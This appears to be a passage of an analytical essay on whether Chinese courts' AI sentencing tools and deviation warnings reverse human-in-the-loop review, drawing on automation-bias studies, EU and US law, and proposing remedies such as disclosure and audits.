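The trial covered 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three interventions for 18 months. Everyone received education on the guidelines at the start. The results come from 16,959 visits during the trial and 14,753 in the 18 months before it, all for infections that did not call for antibiotics. Because a practice could have more than one intervention, the groups in this table overlap.

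| Practices with | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate at month 18 | Extra fall compared with control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The estimated effect of written justification has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points, so a real effect is very likely, though it might be fairly small. The control practices improved by 11 points without it. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the reduction in prescribing from justification as 18 points, more than twice the estimated effect.

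This is good evidence that a one-sided duty to explain can change what professionals do. Other methods can work too, since the emails reduced prescribing by almost as much without asking doctors for reasons. A Chinese court that shows division heads how far each judge deviates from the average may resemble the emails more than the written prompt. If so, abolishing a duty to explain alerts might leave much of the pressure on judges in place.

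An earlier, smaller pilot found no such effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* tested the same three interventions, with 3,276 visits in the year before and 3,099 during the intervention year. Prescribing for infections that did not need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the fall was not significantly linked to any of the three. Doctors may have prescribed less because of the training module or because they knew researchers were watching. Prescribing was already so low that the pilot had little chance of detecting a further difference.

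The pilot's prompt is closer to the rule in the July 2022 press reports than anything in Kentucky or Poland. According to the review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, an alert summarised the guidelines and asked the doctor for a justification that other clinicians could see in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the record. A doctor who cancelled the antibiotic order did not have to write anything.

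Typing a sentence takes little time, so the doctors probably minded having their explanations read more than having to write them. A court could easily copy this by storing each explanation where the court president can read it.

The trial has a large limitation as a guide to judging, because agreeing with the guidelines was nearly always the right choice in the visits it measured. The researchers counted only visits for which the guidelines advised against antibiotics, and they excluded patients with other conditions that might have justified a prescription. A sentencing tool has no comparable standard, since its figure reflects what judges usually did. The trial can't show how many justified departures a duty to explain would also prevent, for example in a fraud case with unusual facts.

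### Accountability for getting the answer right

A duty to explain can cover the quality of the whole decision instead of just disagreement with the recommendation. Psychologists who studied automated aids in aviation tested this idea in the 1990s and around 2000. They distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when a judge overlooks a receipt missing from an AI summary. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction or reading despite other evidence, as when a judge adopts a recommended three-year sentence although the file shows that the money was repaid.

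In laboratory experiments, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These volunteers could not satisfy the experimenters just by agreeing with the machine, because they might have to defend that choice too. In the model, this means the burden of explaining is the same whether they agree or disagree. The experiments also show that expecting questions about accuracy can make people check more carefully before they decide, which the model leaves out.

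Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got less encouraging results with working pilots in *Automation Bias*. Pilots of planes with computerised cockpits flew simulated scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

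The researchers found the pattern after the experiment, by sorting pilots according to their own answers, so it does not establish that accountability works only when people feel accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel that way. Professional pilots also face serious consequences for mistakes every working day, so an experimenter's extra instruction may have added little. Judges who are answerable for life for their cases could react the same way to one more form.

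These experiments are old and used cockpit displays, and the Kentucky tool was a sheet of points. None of these systems wrote legal reasoning to support its answer, as a language model can. Agreement is probably easier to defend today, because a judge required to explain why she accepted a recommendation could submit the software's reasons. Agreeing would then take less work than disagreeing, even if judges had to explain both. To prevent this, a court would have to ask a question that the software's output didn't already answer, such as which pages of the file the judge had checked.

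### What is known about judges in China

The claim closest to the model comes from the unnamed critics in the July 2022 newspaper story, who worried that judges would follow the system to avoid having to challenge it. They thought *c* was high enough to change decisions. The story gives no count of such judges and no example of a case.

Sun Yubao, the Jiangsu judge whose 2022 article the same story drew on, thought instead that people expected too much of AI. Excessive expectations lower *p*, the judge's estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. A judge who overrates the software will follow it even if overriding it takes no effort. From outside, she looks the same as a colleague who spotted the mistake but followed the recommendation to avoid the paperwork. Requiring judges to explain agreement as well as disagreement would help the colleague, but the judge who overrates the software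 needs to see its error rate.

Sun's opinion deserves some weight because his province had both compulsory search reports and deviation warnings. But one judge's view of AI does not measure how his colleagues behave, and his reported point was not about a duty to explain.

Academic work on Chinese courts by Luo, Zheng Xi, and Liu and Li hasn't isolated the effect of an explanation duty on judges, and there may be no study that has. Luo doesn't compare judges who had to justify deviations with judges who didn't, Zheng Xi doesn't measure deference, and Liu and Li's experiment tested something else.

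The foreign results also don't transfer simply to China. Explaining a departure to a division head or court president is a much heavier duty than saying two words to a court officer in Kentucky, which suggests a stronger effect. But a Chinese judge has to write reasons for her judgment anyway. If the leader will accept a copy of them, the extra writing takes a minute, and most of the remaining burden is how the leader reacts. Kentucky's judges also had voters to fear, while a Chinese judge depends on her superiors for appraisal and promotion. Following the software would therefore have to protect her reputation with people inside the court, who may know its weaknesses better than voters do.

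A court with a fixed alert threshold could measure the effect with Albright's second method. In the invented theft case, a draft sentence above 18 months triggered an alert. Researchers could compare how often judges changed drafts of 17 and 19 months before signing. This would measure the combined effect of the alert and the required explanation. To separate the two, the court could keep alerts on in every division but require explanations in only half of them, chosen at random.

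Outsiders would find this much harder, because published judgments contain the final sentence but not the draft. They could look for an unusual number of sentences just inside the limit, which would suggest that judges were trimming their drafts to avoid alerts. But judges also like round figures such as a year and a half, so a cluster at 18 months might have appeared without any software. Comparing sentences from before and after the court introduced its alerts would help distinguish these explanations, if researchers knew the date and the threshold.

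## Do the Chinese rules reverse human-in-the-loop review?

In ordinary human-in-the-loop review, a machine's proposal has no force until a person accepts it, so a judge can dismiss a sentencing suggestion and write her own judgment without explaining why. Critics argue that China's smart courts have reversed this, and that the judge's decision now has to pass a check by the machine. The 2022 Opinions do not reverse the review, and the national rules on similar-case search protect the authority of earlier cases more than that of software. Deviation warnings do reverse it in any court whose leaders make judges justify a draft that the software flags.

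### Three tests for a reversal

A court has reversed the review when three conditions hold together:

- consultation is compulsory, so the judge cannot avoid the machine's assessment;
- disagreeing with the assessment requires reasons and agreeing does not;
- the reasons go to someone with power over the decision or the judge's career.

Each condition is fairly ordinary by itself. Hospitals expect doctors to read laboratory results. A judge who had to note her disagreement in a file that nobody opened would lose a few minutes, and a division head who reads drafts is doing a manager's job. When all three apply, a judge who agrees with the AI can sign at once, but one who disagrees has to satisfy a superior.

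The judge signs the judgment whether the judge checks the AI or the AI checks the judge. A rule that only judges may decide cases, such as article 5 of the 2022 Opinions, therefore doesn't show whether a court has reversed the review.

Luo comes closest to making the whole argument, citing compulsory searches, alerts when drafts deviate, and justifications to court leaders. But these features belong to different tools, and a court may have one without the others.

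As written, the 2022 Opinions set up ordinary human-in-the-loop review. Users may decline AI assistance, and no article requires a judge to give reasons for doing so. A supervisor may still receive AI output about the judge's cases, but the Opinions do not provide for the supervisor to receive an explanation.

Judges must search for similar cases in many situations. The SPC's 2017 implementing opinion for its own judges named the platforms to use, including Faxin and Zhishen ("intelligent trial"), which is the closest the national rules come to making software compulsory. But every judge who searches has to record the results, whichever side they favour. Only a departure from earlier rulings brings in the judges' meeting, court leaders or the adjudication committee, so the extra burden falls on disagreement with earlier courts, not with the software.

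Deviation-warning software compares the judge's draft with other cases whether or not she asks it to, so she can't avoid the assessment. A draft inside the threshold triggers no warning. Warnings also help court leaders, who can refer the case to the committee and who influence the judge's appraisal. It is unclear whether she must give reasons. Luo reports that judges must, but Shanghai's required "feedback" might be no more than a click.

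No known rule makes a judge explain why she rewrote a draft produced by an AI drafting assistant. Luo reports that judges at a court in Jiangsu described the platform as offering "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before the judgment was final. If the right outcome isn't among the choices, a judge may be unable to override the software, even if she is willing to explain why she disagrees. Luo does not name the court or say how many judges described the platform this way.

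| Arrangement | Compulsory consultation? | Reasons only for disagreement? | Powerful reader? | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Opinions | No | No | No explanation to read | No |
| Similar-case search | Often, but of cases, not of AI advice | Partly: all searches need a record, departures need more | Yes | In favour of earlier cases |
| Deviation warnings | Yes, in effect | Yes, where leaders demand a justification | Yes | Yes, in those courts |
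| Drafting assistants | Under no national rule, though hard to avoid in Shenzhen | No, but changing a draft takes more work | Possibly, through logs | No |

A reversal isn't always bad for the defendant. The prosecutors' version of Shanghai's 206 System reportedly had a one-sided rule under which an official who decided to arrest someone against the software's no-arrest recommendation might have to justify the decision or face a later check. That makes detention harder, which many defence lawyers would welcome. A sentencing alert doesn't favour the defendant in this way, because it can flag a lenient draft as easily as a harsh one.

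### How good are the replies?

Courts outside China also explain departures from precedent. An English judge who declines to follow an earlier decision has to show why it doesn't apply, but can usually follow one with much less explanation. Few people regard this as an attack on judicial independence. The comparison is a good defence of the Chinese search rules, especially where a party cites a guiding case and the court responds in its judgment.

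The comparison with precedent is a weaker defence of deviation warnings. An earlier decision comes with facts and reasons, so a judge can distinguish it by showing that the reasons don't extend to her case, but an average of past sentences gives her no reasons to distinguish. In an English court, the parties also propose the precedents, and a higher court can correct the judge's account of them.

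A judge who departs from the benchmark isn't necessarily disagreeing with her colleagues, though defenders can also point out that it consists of past human judgments. The software may produce a figure that none of those judges chose. Suppose it selects ten thefts. Five thieves returned the goods and received 8 months each, and five kept them and received 16, so the average is 12. A judge who gives 12 months to a thief who returned everything will match the benchmark, although all five judges with a case like hers gave 8.

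A judge's reasons can also expose arbitrary or corrupt rulings, but only if the person reading them is honest. A court leader who wants a particular result can use an alert as a neutral-looking pretext to reopen the judge's draft.

The SPC's 2018 opinions guard against pressure from leaders by requiring a full record of their supervision in the case system. But the record will deter a leader only if someone outside that leader's control reads it.

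Chinese judges also answered to superiors long before courts had this software. Fan largely accepts this and treats digital supervision as an extension of an old institutional logic. Under the earlier methods, judges took certain decisions to leaders for approval, and the court graded their files afterwards. Both methods relied on documents that judges had already written, and leaders couldn't know the facts of every case. The platform lets leaders look at any case while the judge is still working on it.

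Whether this is a loss of autonomy depends on the starting point. Alerts on a few drafts look like less control than the old practice, in which a superior endorsed each judgment. But they look like a partial return to that practice if the starting point is the later promise that those who hear a case will decide it. The reply therefore counters the claim that the software ended a period of judicial independence, but it doesn't show that a judge can safely reject the machine's figure today.

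Fan also argues that the system can work even when supervisors aren't watching. He draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard in the central tower is watching them, and so behave as if one always is. In Fan's analysis, a career-minded judge does best by limiting her own discretion and meeting formal standards, because this saves time, avoids liability and raises her output. Fan bases this argument on incentives and doesn't test it against judges' actual decisions. Some judges may care more about the case than about their score.

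Appraisal could make the pressure concrete. Fan quotes a 2021 book on online case handling, edited by Mao Ronghua, which describes guides to the elements of similar cases as the standard for deciding whether a judge got a case wrong. The book also says courts can build these guides into case-handling software. If a court uses the guides in both ways, a judge who ignores the one on her screen is ignoring the standard the court may later use to assess her decision.

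### What changes when software selects the cases?

Suppose the judge in the theft example drafts an 8-month sentence for a thief who returned the goods. Her court sends an alert when a draft sentence differs from the average by more than 3 months. Hers is 4 months below the average, so it triggers an alert, and the division head asks her to explain.

If the platform displays the ten cases, the judge can briefly answer that every judge whose defendant returned the goods gave 8 months. If it displays only the average, she has to argue for leniency against what looks like settled practice. The duty to explain is the same, but it is much harder to meet when she can't see or contest how the cases were selected.

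Yang Zhiwen, a law professor in Shanghai, argues in *On Legal Reasoning Dilemmas of Digital Justice* that nobody can fully standardise the judgment that two cases are alike. He proposes a procedure for objecting to findings of similarity. In the example, an objection that the software had mixed returned and unreturned goods would be enough to dismiss the alert, without any argument about leniency.

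The defence lawyer has even less information. She could try to rebuild the comparison from published judgments, but Papagianneas reports, citing earlier research, that the national judgments site shows only the first 600 results of a search and that courts have removed some cases. Papagianneas thinks the site may serve internal court supervision more than public scrutiny. A court may also have records it never published there, so the lawyer and the software could be using different sets of cases.

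Keeping the explanation internal is also a problem. If the division head is unconvinced and the judge signs a sentence of 12 months, she has to defend it in her published judgment, while her argument for 8 months stays in the court's files.

Later judges can't use that argument. When a court departs from precedent publicly, another court can adopt its reasons, and the law may change. Whether or not an internal explanation persuades the division head, the next judge has to start again. Meanwhile, the new 12-month sentence joins the pool, where it looks like another judge's freely formed opinion of what such a theft deserves.

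### Where the SPC and its critics disagree

The SPC holds that AI assists, judges decide and similar cases should have similar outcomes. Jia, who runs Shanghai's courts, says digital courts must keep the judge in the primary role, protect judicial data and use reliable models, however far the technology develops. He sees no conflict between the judge's role and software that continuously reviews the quality of her work. There is no conflict when the software finds unrefunded fees and wrong interest rates, but there is when it measures a criminal sentence that has no single correct value.

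Papagianneas traces the policy to a belief that automation will turn the administration of justice into a real science, and that science will make judging fairer and more efficient. Anyone who holds that belief would see an unusual sentence as something like a measurement error, and would think it sensible to ask the judge to explain it.

Fan starts from a different view of law, in which a judge has to work out what a rule is for before she can apply it. On this view, two courts are truly consistent when they reason their way to the same result, but not when monitoring, appraisal and shortage of time push them to it. The statistics don't distinguish between these two kinds of agreement, so a falling deviation rate can't settle the dispute.

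Ma Changshan, a professor at the East China University of Political Science and Law, takes a position between them in *The Reshaping Effect of Judicial AI and Its Limits*. He argues that AI greatly improves what courts can do, but that in difficult cases it can promote formal justice (the equal application of rules) and will struggle to achieve substantive justice (a result that is right for the people involved). He therefore wants the courts to keep the technology and add regulation and remedies for algorithmic decisions.

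Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor whose work the July 2022 newspaper story drew on, argued that relying on AI reduces judges' discretion and gives technology companies power over judging. The second criticism matters to the reversal argument because whoever defines a similar case and sets the threshold also decides which judges must explain themselves. For example, a programmer who treats all thefts of similar value as similar cases is making a legal choice, perhaps without noticing.

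Zheng Xi's account of companies taking part in judging supports Zhang Linghan on this point. But in Shanghai, judges propose the models, so a company may have less influence over an alert than the court's managers do.

Luo is concerned about those managers and the Party behind them, not companies, and this affects which reforms would help. Opening a company's code would help against hidden commercial influence, but it would do little for a judge whose court president knows how the alert works and likes the result.

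Luo also argues that appeals mean less when a decision already carries "algorithmic legitimacy". Official reports treat a falling appeal rate as a sign of better judgments, but the rate would also fall if losing parties had come to think appeals were pointless. We can't tell from national totals which explanation is right. Luo gives no figures for the effect on appeals, so the argument is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

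### What European and American law require

The European Union's AI Act lets a person override AI, and the American sentencing statute requires a judge to explain sentences. Neither has all three features of a reversed review.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61 gives bias, error and opacity as the reasons for including them.

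One of the European Commission's examples is software that drafts small-claims decisions from structured data and legal templates. The Commission classifies it as high-risk, with no exemption, because drafting a decision is so close to making it. By that reasoning, a drafting assistant like Shenzhen's would also be high-risk. A deviation warning sent only to a division head is harder to classify, because it helps a manager check a judge and doesn't obviously help anyone apply the law.

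Article 14 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page of the consolidated text, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the person overseeing it, among other things, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide "in any particular situation" not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This last provision closely resembles the freedom in article 5 of the Chinese Opinions. But the European rule is binding legislation and applies to the product's design as well as its use.

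Article 14 has no rule on giving reasons. A European court could require judges to explain in writing whenever they override the system, but not when they agree with it, and argue that they are still able to override it. A judge might reply that she can't in practice if each override puts her promotion at risk. Her reply is plausible, but it depends on a generous reading of "enabled", and the requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

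European judges can't rely on the article yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act's timetable. Under the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.

The American rule predates this kind of software. Federal sentencing guidelines set a range based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The US Supreme Court made the range advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005), but judges must still consider it.

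Section 3553(c) of title 18 of the US Code requires the judge to state in open court the reasons for every sentence. If the guideline range spans more than 24 months and the sentence is within it, she must also explain why she chose that point. If the sentence is outside the guideline range, she must give the specific reason in court and on a written form.

Consultation is therefore compulsory, as it would be in a reversed review, and disagreement takes more explaining than agreement. Even a judge who follows a guideline range of 10 to 16 months has to say why she imposed the sentence, though she can do so briefly.

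Federal judges also give their reasons to a different audience. The defendant hears them, and an appeal court can overturn the sentence if they are inadequate. Federal judges hold office for life, so no division head can give them a poor evaluation for departing from the benchmark too often. That benchmark is a published rulebook, and the defence can dispute the calculation before the judge passes sentence.

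In the theft example, an American defence lawyer could object that the court had used the wrong category, while the Chinese defendant may not know that the court used one at all. The American statute shows that a court can demand more reasons for a departure without hiding the benchmark or the answer. The extra demand may not be harmless, though, since even the lighter duty in Kentucky came with a change in judges' decisions.

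### Which remedies would help?

Requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement would remove the formal asymmetry, but it would take time. A Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year who spent five minutes explaining each accepted recommendation would spend 62 hours on it, nearly eight working days. A court could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, which would take about six hours. Judges wouldn't know which agreements they would have to explain, so they would have some incentive to check them all.

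Even a full set of explanations would not remove the extra blame that a judge risks for a wrong departure.

The software could withhold its recommended figure until the judge had entered a provisional one. Entering a figure takes only a moment, but she would first have to read enough of the file to form a view, so the court would lose some of the time it had hoped to save. It would then have a provisional view that the software hadn't influenced, and a record of how often judges move towards the software's figure, which researchers could use to measure deference.

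The remedy suits sentencing suggestions and predicted outcomes. It would not help with deviation warnings, which already come after the judge has written her draft, and it would change little in Shenzhen, where judges already enter an outcome first. A court would also have to keep the record out of judges' performance appraisals, or managers could use it to identify those who kept their original view.

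Alerts lead courts to examine cases in which a judge departs from the machine's recommendation, so courts mostly miss cases in which a judge wrongly accepts it. To find those errors, courts could audit a random sample of accepted recommendations by having another judge decide each case from the file, without seeing the machine's figure.

Suppose a province's judges accept 10,000 recommendations a year, and 5% of them are wrong. Auditing 200 cases at three hours each would take 600 hours, or about 75 working days. The audit would probably find about ten errors, from which the province could estimate an error rate between about 2% and 9%. This estimate would help the province decide whether to trust the software, but the audit would leave about 490 wrong decisions uncorrected.

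Audits would also reduce the difference in blame between following the tool and rejecting its recommendation, which shared paperwork can't do, because a judge who followed a bad recommendation might now be held responsible for it. But if the court used the results to punish individual judges, they would have to please the auditors as well as their superiors. The court would do better to use the results first to correct or withdraw the tool.

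**Disclosure to the parties** is the only one of these remedies that helps the defendant in the case at hand. Li Siyuan (2022) argues that the defendant's right to challenge evidence should also cover data. He draws on the *Loomis* case in Wisconsin, where the defendant couldn't examine the secret method behind a risk score that the court considered at his sentencing. *Judicial Artificial Intelligence* (Liu Zifan, 2022), a study of the 206 System, calls for disclosure of algorithms. It also proposes using AI to strengthen the parties' side of the case, because AI has so far mostly strengthened the state's.

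Companies would fight full disclosure to protect their trade secrets, and busy courts would have to hear arguments about statistics. But the thief in the example doesn't need the source code. A list of the ten cases, with the facts the software extracted from each, would let his lawyer see that it had mixed two kinds of theft. The facts it extracted from his own case would show whether it had missed the return of the goods. Producing the list should take little work, since the software must already have it.

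Disclosing the alert itself is more difficult because Chinese courts keep deliberations secret, and a notice that the draft was 4 months below an average of 12 would reveal that the judge had intended to give 8. A court could protect that secrecy by always disclosing the comparison cases, whether or not there was an alert. The defence could then argue about the benchmark before the judge signs. It still wouldn't learn that a leader had talked her out of a lighter sentence. To prevent such pressure, the court would have to have the judge put her explanation in the judgment instead of sending it to the leader.
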